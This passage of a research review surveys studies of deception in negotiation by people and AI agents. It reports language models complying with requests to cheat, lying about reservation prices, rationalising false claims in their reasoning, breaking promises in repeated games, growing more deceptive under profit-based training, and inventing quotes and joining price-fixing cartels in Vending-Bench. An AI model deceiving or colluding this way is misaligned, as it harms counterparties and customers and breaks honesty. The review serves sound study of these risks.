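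It is less clear that delegation works by reducing guilt. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions in all four main studies, but found no clear pattern in the answers.

### Dishonest requests in plain language

Most people now instruct AI models in ordinary language, much as they would a human agent. Köbis and colleagues therefore had 390 people write instructions for both a human and a machine in the die-roll task. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own account. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

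In a second task, participants earned money and then had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Principals wanted a machine to declare slightly less of their income than a human agent would, on average 83% compared with 85%.

The agents themselves differed much more. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to other participants, who could earn a bonus by following them, and to OpenAI's GPT-4. Both almost always followed honest instructions. The table shows how often each followed requests to cheat as much as possible.

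| Task | Human agents who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income | 26% | 61% |

Machines can therefore increase cheating even if people don't ask for it more often. In the die-roll task, about 15 in every 100 instructions asked for maximum cheating. At these rates, human agents would carry out about 6 of the 15 and GPT-4 about 14.

The wording of the instructions doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers secretly swapped the two sets, GPT-4 still obeyed dishonest requests written for humans, and many people still refused those written for machines. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied with most requests for full cheating. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

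Warnings reduced compliance, and specific ones worked better than general ones. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the principal's instructions. A company that runs negotiating agents would find this hard to copy, because it would need a separate ban for each kind of lie, such as lying about a faulty transmission or inventing a rival bid.

These tasks also leave out much of what matters in a negotiation, since nobody questioned the reports or retaliated. A false report of a die roll is plainly a lie, whereas many negotiators think it fair to bluff about a minimum price. The results show that delegation can make people more willing to cheat, but not how often a negotiating agent would deceive a buyer.

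### Which tactics people allow an agent to use

Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, asked about negotiation directly. They adapted the SINS scale into a list of 17 tactics, which people rated from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). In the first study, 741 participants imagined negotiating over something important, such as a car or a house. Half imagined doing it themselves, and the others imagined programming an agent to do it. These are the averages for both groups together:

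| Kind of tactic | Example | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining | Opening with an extreme demand | 5.2 |
| Withholding information | Hiding one's bottom line | 5.1 |
| Positive emotion | Seeming to like the opponent | 4.9 |
| Misrepresentation | Exaggerating one's alternatives | 3.7 |
| Negative emotion | Showing anger to win concessions | 3.4 |

The researchers combined withholding, misrepresentation and negative emotion into a single deception score. It averaged 4.17 among people who imagined programming an agent and 3.86 among those who imagined negotiating themselves, a small difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. A second study with 173 people found a similar gap (4.00 versus 3.74), but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

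Among people who imagined negotiating in person, those with more negotiating experience approved of more deception, but experience made no clear difference among those who imagined using an agent. Delegation therefore seems mainly to make novices more tolerant of deception, while experienced negotiators tolerate it either way.

In the second study, experienced people remembered their negotiations as more pleasant than novices did, although Mell and colleagues had suspected that unpleasant negotiations made experienced people cynical. People with less pleasant memories of negotiating approved of more deception only when the researchers compared them with people who had similar amounts of experience.

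*Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018) first reported a laboratory experiment on how a bad negotiating experience affects the tactics people would let an agent use. Participants rated the tactics they would allow their own agent, spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with what they believed was another person's agent, and then rated the tactics again. Some faced a tough agent that opened by demanding nearly everything, and others faced a fair one. None of the agents lied or withheld information.

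| Approval of misrepresentation (1–7) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faced a tough agent | 3.63 | 4.09 |
| Faced a fair agent | 3.96 | 3.84 |

The tough agent made people more willing to have their own agent lie, even though it had been honest with them. The two groups started at different levels by chance, so they were likely to move somewhat closer together, but chance alone would not be expected to reverse their order. The change remained after the researchers controlled for points, so wanting revenge for a low score doesn't explain it. Whether the agent was polite or rude made no clear difference. Mell and colleagues suggest that people respond to hard bargaining by bargaining hard themselves. However, they measured only what people would authorise, which is an imperfect predictor of what people do.

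### Why delegation can also make people fairer

Other experiments suggest that delegation improves people's behaviour. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), participants played simple bargaining games for lottery tickets, either in person or by programming an agent. In the first experiment, 197 proposers divided 20 tickets. In the next two, responders received unfair offers of 2 or 3 tickets. In the last, 96 people sold mobile phones to a buyer who conceded very little.

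| Measure | In person | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets offered, out of 20 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Unfair offers accepted, second experiment | 62% | 39% |
| Unfair offers accepted, third experiment | 60% | 45% |
| Phone negotiations that ended in a deal | 44% | 23% |
| Seller's final demand, out of 760 points | 307 | 484 |

People who used an agent made more generous offers and were less willing to accept unfair ones. De Melo and colleagues think this happens because someone who programs an agent has to decide in advance what it should do in every situation, and so relies more on general principles. In the third experiment, people who had no agent but decided in advance which offers they would accept took 46% of the unfair ones, almost the same as people with agents, which suggests that planning ahead made the difference rather than the machine.

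The clearest sign of consideration for others is the extra 0.8 tickets in the first experiment. The phone negotiation is weaker evidence of fairness, because a seller who demands 484 points instead of 307 from a stubborn buyer may be insisting on a fair deal or just bargaining harder.

These results are compatible with those on dishonesty because the experiments measured different things. De Melo's participants chose how to divide tickets and had no opportunity to lie. A seller could tell her agent to accept a reasonable price and also to keep quiet about the transmission. Specific instructions may also explain some of the difference, since De Melo's proposers had to enter an exact offer, whereas Köbis's participants could turn a dial towards profit. But they can't explain all of it, because people who wrote exact rules for reporting dice rolls still cheated more than those who reported in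 person.

Mell and colleagues first proposed that people start out fairer when they use an agent, then lose this restraint after a tough negotiation. Their larger study in 2020 doesn't fit that account, because people approved of more deception by an agent before they had negotiated with anyone. The best-supported reading is that planning ahead can make people's offers fairer without making them less willing to deceive.

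### Guilt when the other side is a machine

Delegation also affects the person on the other side, who now negotiates with software. If guilt about hurting a person helps keep negotiators honest, they may be less honest with a machine. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016), in *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*, found that people felt more guilt towards humans than towards computers, and made humans fairer offers.

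*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people in a trust game were much less likely to share equally with an AI than with a human. The first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second, who could then take 100 points and leave the first with nothing, or settle for 70 each. Among second players, 75% chose the equal split when a human had trusted them, compared with 34% when an AI had. Participants had expected humans and AI to be about equally cooperative, so distrust doesn't explain the difference. In another of the team's games, people who exploited a kind partner felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI.

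Exploiting an AI may not hurt anyone, since it has no use for points, but exploiting an agent that represents a person hurts that person. When Karpus and colleagues told participants in a trust game that the AI was earning money for an institution, the participants still exploited it.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested whether it helps to say that an AI is acting for a person. Their 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. All the players were people, but the researchers labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human.

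The gap was £0.16 per round when the instructions described the AI as independent and £0.15 when they described it as acting for a human. The data can't rule out a modest benefit from mentioning the human, but they show little sign of one. A car seller who uses an agent might therefore get worse offers simply because buyers know it is an AI.

In the 2018 experiments by de Melo and colleagues, proposers also offered about 0.9 fewer tickets to agents representing other people than to people playing for themselves. This would roughly cancel the 0.8 extra tickets people offered through their own agents. If the two effects simply add up, a market where everyone uses an agent would be no fairer than one where nobody does.

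These studies make it plausible that people would lie more readily to a buyer's agent than to the buyer, but they don't show it, because none of them measured lying.

### Aggressive instructions in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested negotiating instructions in a market with real goods. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Claude agents then bargained with one another on Slack without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

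Some employees wanted a friendly agent, while others wanted one that would bargain hard and start with low offers. Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market to gather more data. Across all four markets, aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid.

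Instructions may still matter despite these results. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than others, but the estimate is so uncertain that they could have saved about $3, a substantial amount when the median price was $12. The buyers and sellers were also colleagues, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive. The choice of model had a clearer effect. Sellers represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, got $2.68 more for the same item than those represented by the smaller Haiku 4.5.

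Anthropic didn't measure lying, so the experiment can't show whether aggressive instructions made the agents less honest. At least one agent did invent facts. While arranging for the person it represented to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it blamed a slow reply on having just moved into a new home.

Aggressive instructions might therefore increase deception without improving prices. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), language models negotiated with rivals in a game of conquest, and those told to negotiate aggressively deceived significantly more often than the standard agents. Betrayal is a more natural part of such a game than of a sale between colleagues. But deception may increase even without aggressive instructions. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training bargaining agents only to maximise their own gains made them more deceptive, although the training did not reward deception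 itself.

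## How often AI negotiators deceive, and whether it pays

Research on people suggests that AI negotiators would lie more when they have private information and when they have more to gain, and that lying would earn them a larger share of the surplus. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models often misled each other about their private information, but most of them gained little or nothing by it.

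### Lies per message in business-school cases

The largest count of deception comes from the PieArena benchmark. Zhu and colleagues had 13 language models bargain in three cases adapted from MBA courses. In one, a homeowner haggled with a contractor over the price of the contractor's work. The other two, a job offer and a licensing deal, involved several issues. Every model faced every other model in both roles. Each agent saw only its own instructions, and the two exchanged messages for up to six rounds.

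The judge model counted false statements of fact. The lie rate is the number of these per message, not the share of negotiations that contained one.

| Model | Lies per 100 messages, all cases | Price only | Several issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 11 | 21 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 29 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 36 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 50 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 35 | 33 |
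| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 24 | 48 |

An agent that sent five messages per negotiation would tell about two lies in each negotiation at Gemini 3 Pro's rate, and about one lie every two negotiations at Grok 4's. Zhu and colleagues also gave the agents a private step for tracking offers and planning, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 27 to 19 but raised the rate of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, from 33 to 46.

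All 13 models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An older model's rate of lying is a poor guide to its successor's. For example, GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5 and told 50% more lies per message.

These rates can't be compared with people's, because nobody has counted people's lies per message in the same cases. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis*, made a narrower comparison. They had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house with instructions similar to those given to people in an earlier study. o4-mini falsely claimed to have an alternative to the deal 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and people 3%. With 100 negotiations per model, gaps this small could be due to chance. When playing the seller, these two models also often revealed their minimum price, against their instructions.

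### Lying to protect private information

Twelve of the 13 models in PieArena, all but Gemini 3 Pro, lied more when they bargained over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent with only a price to discuss has to argue from costs, urgency and rival quotes, which the other side can't check. That fits the prediction about private information, but the cases also differed in their roles and instructions, which could explain some or all of the result.

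Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models haggle over ten cheap groceries, with the same model playing both buyer and seller. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and named a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. The researchers varied whether both agents knew both reservation prices, only the buyer or only the seller did, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's reservation price knew the range it came from.

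Every model averaged below 2 on the judge's honesty scale, which runs from 0 to 4, with 2 meaning that the negotiator withheld a limit without lying. This was true whether one side or both lacked information. In one negotiation over an item worth a few dollars, a seller run by Claude Opus 4.7 overstated its minimum price by about $1.

The researchers compared the honesty of agents with more and less of an advantage. Buyers who knew the seller's limit as well as their own averaged 1.1 for honesty, compared with 1.7 for buyers who knew only their own. For sellers the difference was negligible (1.1 and 1.2). The researchers didn't score honesty when both sides knew everything, so they didn't compare agents that had private information with agents that had none.

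In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) instead varied how strictly agents had to guard a secret. They simulated a workplace chat in which four employees' AI agents divided up the team's tasks. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, had each told a colleague in confidence that they would not work with Bob, who had harassed them. One of them had to work with him, and another agent kept asking for reasons. An agent could give a false or misleading reason, reveal the secret, refuse to explain, or give in.

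Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, which anyone can download, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Among these, 41 made false claims, usually about how well suited their employee was to the other task. Another 66 said nothing false but presented some other true consideration as the real reason. The remaining 28 didn't deceive anyone.

Taraz and colleagues then repeated the experiment with weaker and stricter instructions about confidentiality. The percentages are shares of all 140 agents at each level.

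| Instruction about confidentiality | Revealed the secret | Made false claims | Only misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| Standard | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| Strict | 1% | 28% | 41% |

Telling agents to keep secrets raised the share that deceived from 59% to 76%. A stricter instruction almost stopped agents from disclosing the secrets but didn't increase deception further. Someone who asks a negotiating agent only to keep her minimum price confidential may therefore get an agent that misleads people about it.

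Newer commercial models made fewer false claims in the same setting, with 4 of 20 Claude Opus 5 agents and 2 of 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents making them. But in a variant where a colleague offered Alice's agent a meeting that clashed with Bob's, GPT-5.6 Sol used the colleague's meeting as an excuse in 8 of 10 runs. When Alice had no reason to avoid Bob, agents usually offered to move the colleague's meeting.

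### Whether larger gains lead to more lies

People lied more for a chance at $100 than at $1. A language model doesn't receive the money it bargains over, so a higher price only changes a number in its instructions. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested one small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on goods costing from under $10 to nearly $10,000. Its average honesty stayed between 1.98 and 2.10. Larger models might respond differently, but this result doesn't support the prediction that higher stakes lead to more lying.

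Models may respond more to a goal than to an amount of money. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (posted August 2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. Each customer had a documented right to something the company preferred not to give, such as a refund to her card. In one version, the agent's instructions described the company's interest without telling it to lie. In another, they told it to deny the customer's claim and invent a reason.

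A false statement can come from ignorance, so the researchers first gave each model the policy and the customer's record and asked what she was owed. They scored the conversation only if the model had answered correctly.

| Model | Lied when it only had an incentive | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 84% |
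| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

Some leading models lied in almost none of their conversations in most of the eight kinds of service, from airline refunds to debt collection, while others lied in about half of their conversations without being told to. These rates are averaged over customers with different levels of trust. The benchmark didn't vary the size of the incentive, so it can't show whether a larger incentive would produce more lies.

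GPT-5.5 never lied about what a customer was owed in the customer-service test, but it scored only about 1.1 to 1.8 for honesty when it bargained over groceries. Part of the gap exists because a misleading but true statement lowers the honesty score in the grocery test but doesn't count as a lie in the customer-service test. Models may also treat the two situations differently, just as people forgive a bluff about a minimum price more readily than a lie about a fact.

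### Whether liars got a larger share

In PieArena, agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly better deals. Zhu and colleagues analysed 3,270 agreements covering several issues and controlled for which models were bargaining. When the gap between the two sides' lying rates was one standard deviation larger (about 0.6 lies per message), the share of the surplus going to the agent that lied more was 1.9 percentage points higher. That would be about $37 in the used-car sale, where the two sides had $2,000 to divide.

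Even this small gain may not come from lying, because an agent that lies more in a given negotiation may also push harder in other ways. The analysis left out talks that failed. Among people who paltered (misled with true statements), failed talks cancelled the benefit. A judge rated how suitable each agent seemed for repeat business, and agents with better ratings than their opponents got smaller shares, by about the same margin.

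The models that lied most were not the best bargainers. When they negotiated only over price, GPT-5 won 63% of the surplus on average and told 29 lies per 100 messages, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 42% and told 50. In the bidding contests in *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that were allowed to deceive lied more but did not win more often.

Whether a lie works also depends on how trusting the listener is. In the customer-service test, among the 11 models that lied most when given only an incentive, about 18% of lies worked on suspicious customers and 58% on trusting ones. The customers were simulated, and the researchers designed the trusting ones to check fewer claims, so the figures don't predict how real customers would react.

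### Why knowing more led to worse prices

Game theory predicts that a bargainer who knows both sides' limits will capture most of the surplus from one who knows only its own. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the reverse in all five models. The figures are averages across the models, and the small remainder is surplus lost when talks failed.

| Who knew the other side's limit | Buyer's share of the surplus | Seller's share |
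|---|---|---|
| Both | 54% | 46% |
| Only the seller | 65% | 34% |
| Only the buyer | 34% | 65% |
| Neither | 48% | 52% |

The better-informed agent misled the other but got only about a third of the surplus. The reason is the offers the agents made. Suppose a seller would accept $1.65 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay $2.55. Applying the average offers across all five models to this sale gives roughly these prices.

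| Offer | Both know both limits | Only the seller does |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's opening offer | $1.76 | $1.39 |
| Seller's opening offer | $2.44 | $2.39 |
| Buyer's last offer | $2.08 | $1.97 |
| Seller's last offer | $2.06 | $1.94 |
| Price | $2.07 | $1.96 |

The uninformed buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, so it starts near the bottom of that range. About two thirds of these opening offers were below the seller's limit. The buyer then raises its offer a lot, but because it started so low, it still ends lower than an informed buyer would.

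The informed seller knows that the buyer can afford $2.40 and could hold out for it, but it opens slightly lower than it would against an informed buyer and concedes more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that knowing a deal is possible makes these agents settle for one. The economist Thomas Schelling made the related point in 1960 that weakness can be an advantage in bargaining. An agent that doesn't know its demand is unreasonable can stick to it more easily.

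To measure the effect of messages, the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5.2 with offers alone. When only the seller knew both limits, the price was 18% of the surplus below the midpoint with messages, but only about 10% below without them. The informed seller's misleading messages therefore didn't protect it, and it did better when neither side could talk.

The result may depend on the setup. Each model bargained only with itself, and extreme opening offers might have done worse against a tougher opponent. The two ranges also never overlapped, so every pair had a profitable deal available. Qwen3-8B, the smaller model that the researchers used for training, didn't show the reversal.

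### Training a model only for profit

The bots of 2017 learned to feign interest in worthless items when their training rewarded a high score. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, again using reinforcement learning. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, or zero if the talks failed. It did not depend on whether the messages were true.

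They trained the model as a buyer against an untrained seller, then as a seller against an untrained buyer, using two training methods, GRPO and CISPO. The table covers negotiations in which only the trained side knew both limits.

| Trained role | Method | Price moved in its favour by | Change in honesty (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 45% of the surplus | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | 46% of the surplus | −0.36 |
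| Seller | GRPO | 35% of the surplus | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | 47% of the surplus | −0.72 |

The seller trained with CISPO charged so much that the average buyer lost money. In the rice example, it would have sold for about $2.57 to a buyer whose limit was $2.55. Its deal rate was also 28 percentage points lower than before training. These effects went in the same direction for goods worth up to $10,000, although the training had used only cheap ones.

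The trained models became stronger and less honest, but dishonesty may not explain the extra profit. When the researchers removed the messages, the seller trained with CISPO still got high prices from the buyers that agreed, so its profit per deal came from its offers. Its messages seem mainly to have kept buyers negotiating. In one test, the share of talks ending in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5% when the messages were removed.

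The evidence for buyers is mixed. When only the buyer knew both limits, the buyer trained with CISPO lost nearly all of its price advantage without messages, while the one trained with GRPO lost none. This test removed honest messages along with lies, so it can't isolate the effect of lies.

In a further experiment, a single model learned to play both roles against itself. Prices shifted in the seller's favour, and the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 to 0.43 points when neither side knew the other's limit. More talks also failed, which reduced the surplus the two sides captured together, in one condition from 90% of what was available to 83%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give the largest loss as 14%, but in their detailed results that figure comes from the trained seller facing an untrained buyer. When the trained model played both sides, the loss was about 8%.

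Training that favours a company doesn't always make models lie more. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, rewarding models for outcomes the company preferred did not significantly increase their lying, while training them towards honesty reduced it. Those experiments were modest in size and used a different task. Profit-based training can make a bargaining agent less honest, but the evidence from these negotiations comes from only one small model.

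### Which predictions held

The prediction about private information was the best supported. Models misled each other about their own limits, buyers were less honest when they knew more than the seller, and an instruction to keep a secret increased deception. These results don't show how the same agents would behave if they had nothing to hide.

Incentives affected deception when they were part of a model's training, but not when they were larger prices in its instructions. In the research on people, by contrast, the size of the prize made a difference. How a developer trains an AI agent may matter more than how much money is at stake in a particular deal.

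The prediction that lying improves the liar's share has the weakest support. In PieArena, the link between lying and the liar's share was small, and in the grocery negotiations, informed agents misled the other side and got worse prices. But people who deceived a land seller saved around $4 million when they could not lose the deal. A lie improves the liar's share only if the liar also makes demands that exploit the false belief, which the informed agents in the grocery negotiations didn't do.

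### What a judged lie implies about intent

A judge marks a statement as a lie when it contradicts the speaker's instructions, without determining why the model produced it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that words such as "lying" and "honesty" are metaphors here and don't imply that a model has real intentions.

Some false statements could be mistakes. In PieArena, GPT-4.1 correctly worked out the value of its own final deal only 5% of the time, and Grok 3 15%. The judge didn't count these errors as lies, but a model that handles numbers this badly might also misstate its own limit by accident. The customer-service study reduces this problem by first checking what the model knows about the customer's entitlement. It checks nothing else, so a model that invents a fee or a deadline may still be confused.

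Taraz and colleagues used open-weight models, so they could also read the reasoning that agents wrote before sending a message. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 had written in their reasoning that the claim was false. In 18 of these cases, the agent then wrote arguments for dismissing that concern. Carol's agent, for example, first wrote that calling her "strong" for a task would contradict the evidence, but later concluded that saying so was not a lie.

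When the researchers told agents never to lie on their employee's behalf, the number making false claims hardly changed (30 of 100, compared with 28 without the instruction). But the number making false claims without acknowledging they were false rose from 9 to 16. The rise could be chance, but it suggests that telling agents to be honest might lead them to express fewer doubts about their false claims without reducing how often they make them.

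Taraz and colleagues define deception by behaviour because an agent's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what produced its message. They count an agent as deceptive if it systematically tries to make another believe something false, whatever its written reasoning looks like. A pattern is therefore stronger evidence of deception than a single statement. A seller's agent that is only confused should understate its minimum price about as often as it overstates it, so one that nearly always overstates it is probably not just making mistakes.

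## What happens when AI negotiators meet again

An AI agent that meets each counterpart only once avoids the retaliation and loss of trust that people face when they are caught lying. In several experiments from 2026, language models dealt with each other repeatedly or learned from earlier deals. Exposure made some models' promises more reliable but rarely made the models more cooperative. Some experiments had no penalty for lying.

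### Plans, promises and actions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play simple games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would announce. The agents then announced their intentions in turn and privately chose their actions. Afterwards they all saw who had done what, and each rated its trust in the others from 1 to 5. Before the next round, each agent saw its own ratings and notes again.

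The games let agents make promises they didn't mean to keep, as a car seller might when offering free repairs, but involved no haggling. In one, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2.

| What the group orders | Gain for each cheap order | Gain for each expensive order |
|---|---|---|
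| All cheap | $3.00 | – |
| One expensive, four cheap | $1.80 | $6.80 |
| Four expensive, one cheap | −$1.80 | $3.20 |
| All expensive | – | $2.00 |

Switching to the expensive dish always leaves a diner $3.80 better off, because it is worth $5 more to him and adds only $1.20 to his share of the bill. But everyone does better if they all order the cheap dish than if they all order the expensive one. A selfish diner would therefore promise to order the cheap dish, hope the others order it, and then order the expensive one himself.

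Shi and colleagues tested three models, starting with groups of five agents that all ran on the same model. How often a model broke its promises depended heavily on the game.

| Model | Lowest share of promises broken | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15% (team effort) | 97% (dinner) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (team effort) | 62% (volunteering) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% (fishing) | 99% (visiting a crowded bar) |

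The detailed results imply that, across all the models and games, agents had planned about 79% of their broken promises. In the dinner game, GPT-5.2 and Llama had planned nearly all of theirs. But GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken promises in the volunteering game, where everyone loses $5 if nobody volunteers. It may have changed its choice after seeing what the others announced.

The experiment may have encouraged such planning, because the instructions asked each agent separately what it would do and what it would say. Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine models in a one-off version with no planning step. The models broke 57% of the promises the researchers had assigned them, mostly without mentioning this in their reasoning. But deception doesn't depend on such prompts. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put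 GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation with no mention of deception or strategy. Even agents with fully aligned goals deceived in 29% of their messages.

A broken promise in these games isn't always selfish. In the dinner game, Llama agents broke 98% of their promises, usually by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned $2.99 each, almost the best result the group could achieve. GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly as many promises but ordered the expensive dish every time, and earned $2.00 each.

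### Honest announcements of selfish choices

If exposure disciplined the agents, they should have broken fewer promises after the first round. Some did.

| Model and game | Promises broken in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, dinner | 100% | 6% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2, dinner | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shared pool | 100% | 17% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2, shared pool | 97% | 62% | 5% |
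| Llama 4 Maverick, shared pool | 89% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2, volunteering | 10% | 19% | 33% |

In the shared-pool game, each agent starts with five tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. If agents contribute c tokens on average, their average payoff is

5 − c + 1.5c = 5 + 0.5c

By round 10, GPT-5.2 agents earned 5.03 on average, so they were contributing almost nothing and saying so. Claude agents earned 6.07, which means they were contributing about two tokens each. Both models had become more honest, but only Claude had become noticeably more cooperative.

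Mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 agents also became more honest without becoming more cooperative when ordering dinner. In the first round, about 90% promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they all truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but everyone still earned $2.00. The scores measured whether agents did what they announced, rather than whether they treated each other well.

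The agents could also punish a liar only by ordering the expensive dish themselves, which they had reason to do anyway. They couldn't refuse to share a bill with the liar, whereas people in the ultimatum games could reject an exposed liar's offer. The experiment therefore tests what agents do after seeing a broken promise, but not what would happen if a liar risked losing the next deal.

### When one model keeps losing to another

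Some dinner games that mixed models produced large differences in earnings. In these games, one Llama agent joined four agents running on another model and announced its order first.

| Other four agents | Llama's average gain | Average gain of the others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $0.82 | $2.37 | −$1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.02 | $2.62 | −$2.60 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten. Two diners who order different dishes always end up $5 apart, so the average gaps reflect what the agents ordered. Llama chose the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude, while the other four agents almost always chose the expensive one. Llama lost more when it announced last, after seeing everyone else's promises.

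Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the others' promises as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated promises as non-binding. But in all-Llama groups, agents ordered cheap dishes even though the others had announced expensive ones, so Llama may simply have tended to order cheaply whatever it heard. The result also depended on the group's make-up, since in the detailed results the Llama agents finished $2.85 ahead when two of them joined three GPT-5.2 agents. The gaps were much smaller in several of the other games.

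The risk in choosing a negotiating agent is that the model might keep accepting promises from a counterpart that has already broken several. Testing the model only against copies of itself would not reveal this.

### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, agents learned from bidding contests instead of playing the same partners again. Two agents bid for a client's contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and deadlines. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders claimed. After a contest, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its strategy.

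The table shows the averages for six models that had no instruction either to deceive or to be honest.

| Measure | Before the revision | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contests won | 6% | 37% |
| Contests with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing deception | 48% | 63% |

Lying was already common before the agents revised their strategies, and it became more common afterward. But each agent revised only once, so the experiment can't show whether deception would keep increasing.

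The set-up rewarded only winning. A second copy of GPT-4o counted the lies by checking the bids against the private profiles, but the client never saw its findings. The winner didn't have to do the work it had promised, and no client later refused to hire it. Being caught therefore had no consequences, so the agents had no reason to learn to avoid it.

It is also unclear how much the lies contributed to the extra wins, because the experiment had no bidder that improved its pitch while telling only the truth. Agents told to revise their strategies towards honesty also won more contests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won all of its contests, but these agents weren't honest. Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five deceptive claims per contest after the revision, compared with about three or four before.

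### A simulated year of selling drinks

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, gives a bad reputation more time to hurt an agent. A model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all behaved deceptively in this test. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no such deception by Claude Opus 4.8, which also joined fewer price-fixing cartels, though it made less money. But in June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs, yet it finished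 behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

In July, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. It too invented competitors' quotes, and it broke 11 truces with rivals, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. These are totals across all runs, so a model that agreed to more truces had more chances to break one. Many of the truces were agreements to keep prices high, so breaking them could benefit customers.

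Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026) describes how one truce collapsed. The agents all bought bottled drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then charged $2.14 to undercut them, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused GPT-5.6 Sol of manipulation and matched its price. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

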